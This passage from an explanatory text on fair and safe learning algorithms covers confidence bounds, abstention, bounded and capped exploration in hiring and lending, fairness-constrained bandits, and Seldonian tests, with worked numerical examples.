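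Raji and Dobbe treat both crashes as failures of safe exploration because the companies were collecting data on public roads to improve their software. Most technical work uses the term more narrowly. Nothing suggests that either car chose a risky action to learn from it, so the crashes don't show how well the algorithms described above work. They do provide evidence about human oversight, which several of those methods rely on.

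The same thing could happen in an office. Suppose a hiring agent sends every uncertain case to a recruiter, who has 200 to review by the end of the day and approves the agent's suggestion each time. The firm can show an auditor that a person approved every uncertain case, although nobody examined any of them. Raji and Dobbe argue that researchers should study how safeguards work in real organisations, and that the people a system affects should have a say in what counts as safe. The pedestrian in the Uber case had no part in deciding which risks the company could take.

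### Harms that no cost records

Critics of constrained learning say it only moves the problem, because someone still has to write the right cost. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent could learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. They also argue that costs should transfer between tasks more easily than rewards, since a rule such as "do not strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building.

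The reply is reasonable for physical injury, where most people agree on what to avoid and a sensor can often detect it. It is less convincing for unfair treatment, which may not be visible in any single decision. A person who labels one imagined hire at a time could approve each one without noticing that every trader is a man.

Suppose the hiring agent's only cost is for putting uncertified people in charge of machinery. In a year it makes 120 hires and never does this, but it places every man in trading and every woman in personnel work. Its measured cost is zero, so the multiplier never rises and the shield never blocks a decision. The firm could add the gender gap as a second constraint, but until it does, the agent meets its safety requirement despite the gap.

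## How caution can preserve a bias, and how controlled exploration can correct it

Most of the methods in the previous section treat uncertainty as a reason not to act. Avoiding an uncertain speed setting on a robot arm reduces performance somewhat, but avoiding people from a group on whom the agent has few records can shut the whole group out. The agent then never gets the records that would end its uncertainty about them.

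### The same success rate from 2,000 cases and from 20

Suppose a firm's records show that 1,600 of 2,000 men succeeded in a job and 16 of 20 women did, so the success rate is 80 per cent for both. The firm tells its agent to hire from a group only if it can be 95 per cent confident that the group's success rate is above 70 per cent. The agent checks this with a lower confidence bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent outcomes between 0 and 1:

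lower bound = observed rate − √(ln(1/0.05) / 2n)

Here n is the number of cases. The margin is 0.03 for men and 0.27 for women. The lower bounds are therefore about 0.77 for men and 0.53 for women, so the agent hires only men.

Even 19 successes in 20 cases would not have been enough, since 0.95 − 0.27 is 0.68, which is below the required 0.70. All 20 cases would have had to succeed, and the chance of that is only 1 per cent for a group with a true success rate of 80 per cent. At an observed rate of 80 per cent, the lower bound reaches 0.70 after 150 cases. The agent needs 130 more results, but its rule stops it from collecting any. Unlike in the earlier example of the five women, where a wrong estimate was never corrected, the estimate here is right and the margin alone keeps women out.

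Better statistics would help a little. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for yes-or-no outcomes, and an exact calculation gives women a lower bound of about 0.60, which would pass 0.70 after roughly 65 cases in total. But a firm that set aside one post a month for women would need almost four years to collect the 45 more cases required. Meanwhile, the agent would be turning away a group that probably meets the standard. With a uniform prior, the probability that the women's true rate is above 0.70 is about 80 per cent.

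An optimistic agent adds the margin instead of subtracting it, and hires from any group whose upper bound is above 0.70. The men's upper bound is 0.83 and the women's is above 1, the highest possible rate, so the agent hires from both groups. The margin for women then shrinks with each result.

An optimistic agent makes more bad hires when the group really does worse. Suppose that 10 of the 20 women succeeded and that half of all women would succeed if hired. The upper bound would fall below 0.70 after about 38 cases. By then the agent would have hired 18 more women, about nine of whom would have failed.

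Whether to use the lower or the upper bound depends on how much harm a failure could cause. A firm should use the lower bound if a failed trial could drop a load from a crane, but the upper bound makes more sense for a desk job where failure means a quarter of poor work. An agent can also use both, with a pessimistic bound on the risk of injury and an optimistic one on job performance.

### When abstaining widens the gap

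Instead of being pessimistic or optimistic, an agent could decline to decide uncertain cases and pass them to a person. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Their models gave an answer only when their confidence was above a threshold, with confidence defined as

confidence = ½ ln(p / (1 − p))

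where p is the probability the model assigns to its answer. Confidence is 0 when p is 50 per cent and 1 when p is about 88 per cent.

As the models abstained more, their average accuracy on the remaining cases rose on every dataset, but accuracy for the worst-off group often did not. Accuracy for that group fell on the celebrity photographs described earlier, where the model classified most blond men as dark-haired. On a set of sentence pairs, where the model judged whether one sentence follows from the other, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst-off group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next-worst group, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

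To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. Suppose that margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in three groups, with averages of 1, 0.25 and −0.25, and that the model abstains when its confidence is below 1:

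| Average margin | Accuracy if the model answers everything | Accuracy if it abstains | Share of cases it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Abstaining makes the model less accurate for the last group because most of its confident answers there are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that abstaining raises a group's accuracy if the model is right at least half the time when it answers everything, and lowers it otherwise. Their proof covers symmetric distributions that meet a condition on their shape, such as the bell curve.

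The middle row shows that a group can gain and still fall further behind. As a benchmark, the researchers imagined spreading the same numbers of right and wrong answers without regard to group. A model can match this benchmark for the worst-off group at every threshold only if that group has enough borderline cases. If its error rate is 20 per cent and everyone else's is 5 per cent, borderline cases must be at least four times as common in that group.

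A model trained to detect fluid around the lung in X-rays can learn to detect chest tubes instead, because doctors often treat the fluid with a tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment. If the model confidently clears one of these patients, passing doubtful cases to a doctor will not catch the mistake.

Reducing the gap before allowing the model to abstain was the remedy that worked. When the researchers trained models to minimise the error of the worst-off group, as Sagawa and colleagues had done, abstaining improved that group's accuracy on all five datasets. That training requires a record of each person's group, and a developer with 20 cases from a group can hardly tell whether the gap has closed.

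Jones and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the answers the models gave. They left open what the drawbacks of abstaining are and whether it is fair to abstain more often for some groups. In hiring, the agent also learns nothing from referring applicants to a recruiter unless the recruiter hires some of them.

### Exploring just below the threshold

Collecting the missing results means accepting some people whom the current rule would reject. The lending policies of Kilbertus and colleagues gave every type of applicant some chance of a loan, however low their score. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2021), in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, proposed exploring only just below the threshold to reduce the losses from exploration.

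In their model, a bank gives each applicant a score and sets a threshold θ. It bases the threshold on its estimates of how scores are distributed among people who would repay and people who would not, and it may estimate these separately for each group. In each round, the bank:

1. calculates θ and a floor L below it;
2. lends to everyone at or above θ, lends to people between L and θ with probability ε, and rejects everyone below L;
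3. updates its estimates using all the borrowers between L and θ and a random share ε of those above θ;
4. recalculates θ and L, and usually lowers ε as the estimates improve.

The random share in step 3 prevents high scorers from being over-represented in the data, much as dropping records did in the policing model. The floor comes from

F(L) = 2F(ω) − F(θ)

where F(x) is the estimated share of non-repayers who score below x, and ω is a reference point such as their median. This places ω in the middle of the non-repayers between L and θ. Suppose the bank estimates that non-repayers' scores follow a bell curve with a median of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold is 60. The floor is then 40. If more than half of the non-repayers in that band turn out to have scores above 50, the bank's estimate was too low, so it raises it. A bank that wants less risk can put ω at the 60th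 percentile instead, which raises the floor to about 46.

The researchers prove that a bank that never explores overestimates the scores of both repayers and non-repayers, because it observes results only for high scorers. As a result, it may set its threshold too high. With bounded exploration, the estimates converge to the truth if each score distribution has a single peak, only one feature of it is unknown (such as its average), and the threshold stays between the reference points for the two kinds of borrower. One of Kilbertus and colleagues' simulations shows why the single peak matters. People with good prospects fell into two separate ranges of scores, and a floor between the two could permanently hide the lower range.

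An extended version, *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025), compares bounded exploration with exploration without a floor. On artificial data, both corrected the estimates, but exploration without a floor did so faster and with fewer wrong decisions overall. Bounded exploration did better when the researchers weighted errors more heavily the further the person was from the threshold. A bank would therefore want the floor if one very bad loan costs it more than several borderline ones.

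The researchers also used the records of 48,842 people from the 1994 American census to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They started from a skewed sample of 2.5 per cent of the data and let the rest arrive over time. Accuracy improved, and the true-positive-rate gap between white and non-white people narrowed. But the data included only 1,080 high earners who were not white, and the estimate for them was still wrong when the records ran out. It reached the right value only after the researchers added artificial cases. The method works most slowly for the groups with the least data, which need it most. The test provides no evidence about gender gaps, because it compared racial groups and used sex as one of the inputs to the score.

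If the bank combines the method with a fairness rule and lowers its threshold for a disadvantaged group to equalise true positive rates, it accepts more people from that group straight away. But this narrows the band between floor and threshold, and the researchers prove that the estimates for that group then improve more slowly.

The fairness rules in the 2025 paper apply only to the bank's ordinary decisions, as the researchers acknowledge, so its exploration can still treat men and women unequally. Suppose the band contains 30 per cent of the men the bank would otherwise reject, but only 10 per cent of the women it would otherwise reject. If ε is 10 per cent, exploration gives loans to 3 per cent of those men and 1 per cent of those women.

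### Small loans and internships

The 2025 version also lets the bank explore with something smaller than a full loan, such as a micro-loan. Similarly, an employer could offer an internship. A failure then costs less, but the result is less reliable evidence, because some people who repay a small loan would default on a large one.

Suppose a firm gives internships to 100 people. Forty would succeed in the permanent job, and half of the other 60 still complete the internship. In the model, the firm records all 70 who complete it as suitable, although only 40 are. Yang and colleagues prove that, for bell-shaped scores, such errors leave the next threshold further from the best one on average than full trials would.

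They also prove that the smaller trials can still cost less in total. The proof uses two periods, with exploration only in the first, and holds if

(1 − N₂/N₁) × (B × u − M × q) ≥ b × (1 − γ) × u

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two periods, and u and q are the shares who are unsuitable and suitable. B is the loss from a full loan to an unsuitable person, b is the loss from a small one, M is the loss from rejecting a suitable person, and γ is the chance that an unsuitable person passes the small trial. When bad loans are the main expense, the left side is positive only if fewer people apply in the second period than in the first. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover a bank that expects to use its agent for years, because more people will apply in the second period. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and small trials still had the lower total cost in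 simulations on census and credit records with 500 people in each period.

### A cap on failed loans

Keswani and colleagues limit exploration by what it costs in each round instead of by score. The bank chooses the largest share of its loans, α, that may go to people who fail to repay. It then divides applicants into those whose type it has already observed often enough and the rest. For the familiar types it uses a model trained to keep failures below a stricter limit, β. It spends the difference on exploring the other types:

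exploratory loans = ordinary loans × (α − β) / (1 − α)

With α at 15 per cent, β at 10 per cent and 85 ordinary loans, the bank can make 5 exploratory ones. Even if all five borrowers default, there are at most 8.5 + 5 = 13.5 failures among 90 loans, which is exactly 15 per cent. Once the bank has made enough exploratory loans to a type of applicant, it treats that type as familiar.

The bank can choose applicants for exploration in several ways. Giving everyone an equal chance ignores the model's predictions, while favouring people with good predicted results can repeat the model's bias. The paper's fair version uses the predictions but also gives more weight to groups that make up a larger share of the unfamiliar applicants.

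They tested the method on Californian census records, comparing white and Black people, and on 1,000 German credit records, comparing men and women. A successful loan earned 200 and a failed one lost 500. The table shows average revenue per round, in thousands, and the true-positive-rate gap:

| Method | Revenue, census | Gap by race | Revenue, credit | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped exploration, no fairness rules | 71.5 | 8 points | 6.4 | 8 points |
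| Capped exploration, fairness rules throughout | 74.1 | 6 points | 8.8 | 6 points |
| Fairness rule, no deliberate exploration | 71.1 | 11 points | 8.7 | 6 points |
| Exploring policies of Kilbertus and colleagues | 44.9 | 9 points | 9.7 | 9 points |
| Bounded exploration (2021) | −14.7 | 12 points | −1.7 | 6 points |

On the census records, capped exploration with fairness rules earned almost as much as a model trained on complete data, which earned 75.7. Bounded exploration lost money because 35 per cent of the loans it made failed. That failure rate is much worse than its designers' results suggest, probably because its floor limits how far down the bank explores but not how many loans fail in a round.

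The gender results are weaker. The fair models with and without deliberate exploration had the same 6-point gap and nearly the same revenue. The gaps also varied by about 6 points between runs, so these experiments do not show that exploration reduced a gender gap.

The guarantees also depend on conditions that a firm would find hard to meet. The proofs require the number of applicants per round to grow with the number of distinct types of person, and 20 yes-or-no traits already make more than a million types. They also assume that every result arrives before the next round, but the hiring agent chooses monthly and waits six months for ratings.

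### Choosing whom to interview

Exploring through interviews costs less than exploring through loans or hiring. *Hiring as Exploration*, the study of a Fortune 500 firm described in the background section, used 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm rejected 95 per cent of applicants on their résumés, and one in ten interviews led to a hire.

Li and colleagues trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017 and let them choose among later applicants, in rounds of 100. Both predicted the chance that the firm would hire the person if it interviewed them. The exploring model then added a bonus for being unlike earlier interviewees:

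score = predicted chance + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x lists the applicant's features, x̄ lists the average of each feature in the data, and V adds up how much past interviewees varied in each feature and in combinations of features.

Suppose the model uses a single feature, whether an applicant studied theatre, and 50 of 1,000 past interviewees did. The bonus is then 0.27 for a theatre graduate and 0.01 for anyone else. A theatre graduate with a predicted chance of 0.10 scores 0.37 and beats another applicant with a predicted chance of 0.20, who scores 0.21. After 10,000 interviews with the same mix, the bonus for theatre graduates falls to about 0.09. If their predicted chance is still 0.10, the other applicant now wins by 0.20 to 0.19. The variety bonus in the language-model hiring game depended only on how often the agent had tried a group, whereas this bonus fades as evidence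 comes in. Any gain for a group therefore lasts only if its members do well.

The bonus depends on all of an applicant's features, including education and work history, so an applicant from a well-represented group can also get a large bonus. This is probably why the exploring model more than doubled the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants without anyone setting a target. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the models, both still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than recruiters had. The exploring model also picked better candidates than an exploit-only model with fixed quotas for each group.

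The study's results for women differ from its results for race because the exploit-only model also raised women's share of interviews. Women made up about a third of both applicants and hires, so the model had plenty of data on them. A firm whose past engineers were nearly all men could get a different result.

In an extension, Li and colleagues simulated changes over time in how likely different applicants were to be hired. The exploring model learned about these changes more effectively. An exploit-only model that has stopped selecting applicants from a group gets no new data to show that the group has improved.

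### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

The models often chose applicants whom the firm had rejected without an interview, so nobody knows whether the firm would have hired them after one. The researchers approached this problem in three ways, each with a different weakness.

The simplest comparison looked only at people the firm had interviewed. Among them, applicants with high scores from either model were much more likely to be hired than those with low scores. How strongly the recruiters had favoured an applicant had almost no relationship to whether the firm hired them. But recruiters might already have screened out the worst applicants, which would make their judgement look less useful than it was.

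The researchers therefore used the interviewed people to stand in for similar people without interviews:

estimated hire rate = average over interviewees of m × y / p

Here m is 1 if the model would have picked the person, y is 1 if the firm hired them, and p is the chance that recruiters would interview someone like them. Dividing by p gives more weight to people whom recruiters rarely interview, as in the lending calculation of Kilbertus and colleagues. The resulting hire rates, reported earlier, were 32 per cent for the exploit-only model, 27 per cent for the exploring model and 10 per cent for the recruiters.

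The calculation goes wrong if recruiters noticed something missing from the data. They never met the applicants and saw little beyond standard form fields, but they did see the name of each university, while the researchers had only broad categories.

To check for this, the researchers used the firm's random assignment of applicants to screeners, some of whom were much more lenient than others. If screeners could spot hidden quality, the people whom strict screeners passed should have done better in interviews, but they did not. The researchers then looked at borderline applicants, whom a lenient screener would pass and a strict one would reject. Those with high scores from the exploring model were more likely to be hired than those with low scores, and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. This supports using the model to decide borderline cases, though it is weaker evidence about applicants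 whom no screener would have passed.

Two other limits affect all three estimates. First, "hired" means that this firm made an offer and the applicant accepted, so the measure includes any bias among its interviewers. The researchers had performance ratings for only a small number of people. Second, the models could learn only from people whom both they and the recruiters had chosen. If the exploring model selected fifty theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could learn from only those five. Its uncertainty therefore fell more slowly than it would have in real use, which kept the bonuses high and may account for some of the increase in Black and Hispanic interviewees.

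### Who bears the cost of exploring

The firm bears part of the burden of exploration. Li and colleagues estimate that it would have made five fewer hires per hundred interviews with the exploring model than with the exploit-only one, but 17 more than with its own recruiters. Whether exploration is a loss for the firm therefore depends on whether it would otherwise use the exploit-only model or its recruiters.

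Each exploratory interview also took a slot from another applicant, because the models filled the same number of interview slots as the recruiters had.

An agent's exploration can help or harm the person it is tried on. An interview takes an afternoon and might lead to a job, but a borrower who defaults on a loan can end up in financial trouble with a damaged credit record, as Keswani and colleagues point out. Their cap keeps the bank's failures in each round to a tolerable number, but it doesn't protect the borrowers who default.

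Any scheme that deliberately explores more on neglected groups also exposes them to more of the harm when exploration fails. Suppose a bank makes 100 exploratory loans, all to women, and 40 of the borrowers default. The other 60 women repay loans they would otherwise have been refused, and later women benefit from what the bank has learned, but all 40 defaults fall on women. If the bank split the loans evenly between men and women, both groups would share the defaults, but the bank would learn about women half as fast.

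One group can also disadvantage another just by being available to hire. In the example with 20 women and 2,000 men, a firm that received applications only from women would have to hire some of them, and would soon learn that 80 per cent succeed. Because the firm can hire men, whose performance is already well documented, it can fill its jobs without learning this about women.

The burden of exploration can be reduced or shared. Small loans and internships limit the harm from a failure. A bank could write off exploratory loans that fail and not report them as defaults. The bank, which wanted the data, would then bear the loss instead of the borrower. If thirteen firms pooled ten new cases each, they would have the 130 that the agent needed under Hoeffding's bound, although success in one firm's job may not predict success in another's. A lottery among applicants just below the threshold would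 give people with similar scores an equal chance of being selected for exploration.

### Consent, and the cost of never exploring

A serious objection to exploring on people without telling them is that it uses them as a source of data, mainly for the benefit of the firm and later applicants. Researchers who test a drug normally have to ask participants first, explain the risks and let them leave, but an applicant may never learn that the decision was partly an experiment. Asking for permission does not fully solve this, because someone who badly needs a job or a loan will find it hard to refuse.

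The objection is strongest when the exploratory decision can leave a person worse off than a refusal would have, as with a loan they can't afford. It is weaker for interviews and many jobs, where the person has asked for what the agent gives them. Even then, they may want to know that the agent was unsure, because someone who leaves a secure job for one where the firm privately gives them an even chance of succeeding takes a risk they don't know about.

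An agent that never explores also makes decisions about people without their consent. If 50 women apply each year to the firm with 20 records of women, and 80 per cent of them would succeed, the cautious agent turns away 40 suitable women every year for as long as the firm uses it. Under the exact calculation, about 45 more hires would settle the question if women kept succeeding at the same rate, and about nine of those hires would fail. The firm's records would show the nine failures, but they would not show the rejection of 40 suitable women a year as a mistake. A manager who compares the two policies using only those records will therefore tend to choose caution even where it does more harm.

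The comparison changes if women's true success rate is 50 per cent, and the firm cannot know beforehand which case it is in. That uncertainty is a good reason to start with small trials and stop if the results are bad, but refusing to explore can also do harm.

Consent to exploration is more practical in some settings than in others. In hiring, a firm could announce that it fills one interview slot in ten by lottery from applicants just below its threshold, and let people opt out of the lottery without affecting the rest of their application. The applicant who would otherwise have had that slot has not agreed to lose it, but the same is true of anyone who loses a place because of the selection rule a firm chooses.

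## Making fairness a condition the learner must meet

A constrained learner limits only the harms that its cost measures, so a firm that wants its agent to treat men and women fairly has to write unfairness into the cost. The simplest way is to pick a fairness measure and set a limit on it, such as:

|selection rate for men − selection rate for women| ≤ 0.05

The choice of measure determines what the limit prevents. The agent in the earlier example, which put every man in trading and every woman in personnel work, would meet this limit if it hired men and women at the same rate. A limit on the gap between the shares of newly hired men and women who go into trading would prevent that sorting, but it would still allow the agent to hire 100 men and 20 women if it put half of each group into trading.

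A gender gap exists only across many decisions, so some researchers impose a rule on every choice between candidates, and others test a whole policy before anyone uses it.

### Never favouring the worse candidate

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, proposed a rule for bandit problems. An agent may give candidate i a higher chance of selection than candidate j only if i really is better:

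π(i) > π(j) only if μ(i) > μ(j)

Here π is the probability of selection and μ is the true expected reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent must follow this rule in every round, including while it is still learning. The rule compares individuals, so it allows different selection rates for men and women if their qualifications differ.

An agent that already knew everyone's true value could follow the rule without giving up any reward, by always picking the best candidate and breaking ties at random. Following the rule is harder while the agent is still learning those values. In the earlier choice between a man with a slightly higher predicted rating and a woman about whom the agent has very little data, an agent that only exploits picks the man, while one that ranks people by upper confidence bound picks the woman. Either choice breaks the rule if the other candidate is better. Until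 the agent can tell which of them is better, it has to give both the same chance of being picked.

Joseph and colleagues' algorithm, FairBandits, gives each option a confidence interval, the range between its lower and upper confidence bounds. In each round, the agent:

1. finds the option with the highest upper bound;
2. links any two options whose intervals overlap, and keeps every option that a chain of links connects to the top one;
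3. drops the other options for good;
4. picks one of the remaining options at random, with equal probability, and updates its interval.

Here is an invented example with four groups of applicants:

| Group | Confidence interval | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 to 0.90 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.60 to 0.75 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.50 to 0.65 | 1/3 |
| D | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0 |

A and B might be equally good, so the agent must give them equal chances. The same is true of B and C. A and C must therefore have equal chances too, even if the agent is confident that A is better than C.

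This rule would have prevented the lockout in the example of the five women. If 80 per cent of each group would succeed, the intervals for men and women overlap as long as both contain the true rate, so the agent keeps hiring from both groups.

The fairness condition leads to more failed hires when the groups' success rates differ. Suppose 80 per cent of one group would succeed and 70 per cent of the other. With δ at 5 per cent, the intervals given by the paper's formula overlap until the agent has hired about 4,500 people from each group. By then it has had about 450 more failures than if it had always hired from the first group. A firm that hires ten people a month would need about 75 years to make those 9,000 hires.

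Joseph and colleagues prove that part of this delay is unavoidable. With k options, an ordinary algorithm starts to do well after a number of rounds roughly proportional to k, while any fair algorithm can need a number proportional to k³. For ten options, those factors are 10 and 1,000. In their proof, the success rates of neighbouring options are either equal or about 1/(3k) apart. The agent needs on the order of k² results from each option to tell neighbours apart, and until then it has to try all k options equally often.

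When applicants also have individual features, how quickly a fair agent learns depends on how those features determine success. If the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, the agent can learn reasonably quickly. If success requires every item on an unknown list, such as a degree, a licence and a clean driving record, the number of rounds it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) extends the rule to large pools with any number of people from each group, and to firms that hire several people at once. The agent still must not prefer one applicant to another until it is certain who is better.

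The rule still permits some discrimination. It forbids favouring a worse candidate but does not require favouring a better one. An agent could therefore follow the rule while picking the man whenever he is better and tossing a coin whenever the woman is better. If each is better half the time, men would get 75 of 100 posts on average.

### Why the cost grows when decisions have long-run effects

Hiring also changes the firm, and so affects later hiring. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the rule to this setting by comparing long-term rewards instead of immediate ones. An agent may favour one action over another only if the favoured action leads to a higher total reward, assuming the best decisions afterwards. A rule about immediate rewards would stop a firm from recruiting in unfamiliar places if this lowered output at first, even if it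 gave the firm better staff later.

Their proof that this can be very slow uses a chain of states. In each state, the agent can go right to the next state or left back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. If it gives 0.5, left and right are equally good everywhere. The agent cannot rule this out until it has seen the last state, so the rule requires it to choose left or right with equal probability at every step until then.

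With 20 states, the agent needs to take 19 steps to the right in a row. If it chooses each direction by coin toss, this takes 2²⁰ − 2 steps on average, or about a million, and each extra state roughly doubles that number. An agent free to prefer untried states could arrive in as few as 19 steps.

Jabbari and colleagues tried two ways to relax the rule. If the agent may give a worse action a slightly higher probability, learning time still grows exponentially with the number of states. If it may instead favour an action that is worse by at most a small amount α, their algorithm, Fair-E³, learns in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states. But that time still grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ determines how far ahead the agent plans. With two actions, this contributes a factor of about 1,000 if γ is 0.9 and about 10³⁰ if γ is 0.99. No algorithm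 that meets this second rule can avoid exponential growth of this kind. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) is a more recent study of such drawbacks.

Jabbari and colleagues are wary of excusing the agent from the fairness rule while it learns, or in a small share of its decisions. An agent may learn for a long time, or never stop learning, and the people it meets during that time would be treated unfairly. If a firm excuses 1 per cent of decisions and women make up 1 per cent of applicants, the agent could treat every woman who applies unfairly.

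### When the ratings are biased against a group

So far the agent has learned from accurate ratings. Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, studied an agent whose feedback systematically favours one group:

observed rating = true value + zω + noise

For the hiring agent, z could be +1 for men and −1 for women, and ω is the unknown bias. The true value is a weighted sum of the applicant's features. The agent's objective is to maximise true value, but it observes only the ratings. If it treats the ratings as true values, it can keep choosing the wrong group forever.

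Suppose the two most promising kinds of applicant are men with long experience, whose ratings average 0.80, and women with a specialist degree, whose ratings average 0.70. The managers may be underrating women, or the degree may be worth less than the experience. The firm cannot find out which explanation is right by hiring more people of these two kinds.

The firm could find out by hiring some junior men and women with nearly identical records. If the men's ratings average 0.50 and the women's 0.30, the difference of 0.20 is twice the bias, so ω is 0.10. The corrected values are 0.70 for the experienced men and 0.80 for the women with the degree, which reverses the ranking. But each junior hire has a true value of only 0.40, half that of the best applicants. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent can find the best option by sampling only options that might still be the best, but here it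 may have to choose people it already knows are not the best.

Gaucher and colleagues' algorithm compares options within each group, because the bias affects everyone in a group equally and so doesn't change their ranking. It also estimates the bias, using the mix of options that loses the least reward in the process. If estimating the bias would lose too much reward compared with what it could gain, the algorithm stops and uses the best option it has found.

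In the worst case, the total loss after T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), compared with T^(1/2) when feedback is unbiased. Ignoring constants, the loss after a million rounds would be 10,000 instead of 1,000. This extra loss can disappear if all the near-best options belong to one group.

The method corrects unfair measurement, but it does not share out opportunities. Once it has identified the group with the best option, it discards the other group. Gaucher and colleagues note that most work on fairness in bandits aims instead to guarantee that the agent chooses each option often enough. A firm that used the method to choose between kinds of applicant would probably need that guarantee too.

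### Testing a policy before anyone uses it

Rules on every choice are very restrictive because they apply before the agent has learned anything. The alternative is to learn from existing data and release only a policy that passes a test. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues set out a general way to do this in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

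The user defines a function g that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, and chooses a permitted failure probability δ. The designer of the algorithm then has to ensure that

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from them. If δ is 5 per cent and many users each drew their own data from the same population, at most one in twenty would receive an unacceptable model.

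The basic algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. Using only D₁, it looks for the model that performs best among those it expects to pass the test.
3. It tests this one candidate on D₂.
4. It returns the candidate if it passes, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

The usual version of the test is

mean(ĝ) + (s / √n) × t ≤ 0

Here ĝ is a set of n estimates of g from D₂, s is their standard deviation, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution. For large n and a δ of 5 per cent, t is about 1.65. The second term is a safety margin that makes the left side an upper confidence bound on unfairness.

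Suppose a firm wants to be sure that its agent does not overrate men, relative to women, by more than 0.05 on average. It pairs each man in D₂ with a woman and subtracts 0.05 from the difference between their prediction errors. With an average difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the results are:

| Pairs in the test | Mean of ĝ | Safety margin | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
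| 400 | −0.03 | 0.041 | +0.011 | No solution found |
| 1,000 | −0.03 | 0.026 | −0.004 | The algorithm returns the model |

The model is the same in both rows, but 400 pairs are too few to show that it is fair enough.

The test needs separate data because the algorithm chose the candidate for its results on D₁, which were partly luck. For the same reason, the firm cannot keep submitting new candidates to the same test data until one passes. With δ at 5 per cent, up to one in twenty unfair candidates would pass by chance.

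The t-test is only approximate unless the estimates follow a bell curve. Thomas and colleagues also built an exact version from Hoeffding's inequality, but it needs far more data. In an artificial example with job applicants, the t-test version returned a model more than half the time once it had about 10,000 records, while the exact version needed about 300,000.

Unlike this test, a Lagrange multiplier only pushes the measured value towards its limit and gives no probability that the limit will hold for new people.

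### Predicting the grades of 43,303 students

Thomas and colleagues tried the method on the records of 43,303 students at a university in Brazil. The task was to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance-exam scores. A university could use such predictions to screen applicants. The researchers measured unfairness as

(average prediction error for women) − (average prediction error for men)

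where the error is the predicted grade minus the actual one. This measure allows women and men to have different average predictions if their real grades differ.

They compared three standard methods, a linear model with a fixed penalty for unfairness, and Seldonian linear models that had to keep the gap within 0.05 with a probability of about 95 per cent:

| Method | Gap, in grade points |
|---|---|
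| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 1.0 | −0.04 |
| Seldonian, no penalty | 0.03 |
| Seldonian, penalty weight 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Seldonian, penalty weight 1.0 | 0.01 |

The standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, even though their only inputs were exam scores. The fixed penalty worked with one weight and failed with the other, and a user could not know beforehand which weight to choose. The Seldonian models met the limit with either weight, and the algorithm never returned "no solution found".

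A linear model with no gender input can close this gap only by changing how much each exam counts, in a way that raises women's predictions relative to men's. Adding a constant to every prediction would raise women's and men's predictions equally.

The Seldonian models were fairer but had a slightly higher mean squared error than the standard ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use, but a gap of more than a quarter of a grade point could easily decide who gets a place.

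The researchers also trained models to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, applying five fairness measures one at a time. Users can type such a rule as a formula. UMass' *AI Safety*, the team's guide, gives the example |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, which limits the gap between male and female students in the share of successful students whom the model wrongly predicts will fail. The Seldonian models stayed within the permitted failure rate under all five measures. Two other methods designed for fairness each exceeded that rate under at least one measure.

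With little data, though, the Seldonian algorithms were often less accurate or returned no model. A model could also meet the fairness limits and still treat men and women quite differently, because the limits allowed a gap of 15 percentage points in selection rates and 20 points in the equal-opportunity test.

### The same test for insulin doses and bandit problems

The test can also be used for constraints other than fairness. Thomas and colleagues used it to adjust how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, so they defined g as the increase in low blood sugar compared with the current dosing policy. They ran 200 trials on a detailed simulator of human metabolism.

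A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy, and it could improve on the original policy with one to five months of data. A doctor can use such a system without knowing which settings would cause a bad day, as long as they can recognise one in the records.

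This constraint compares a new policy with the old one. In hiring, a similar constraint would guarantee only that the agent is no more unfair than the recruiters it replaces. If the recruiters had a 20-point gap, the agent could keep it.

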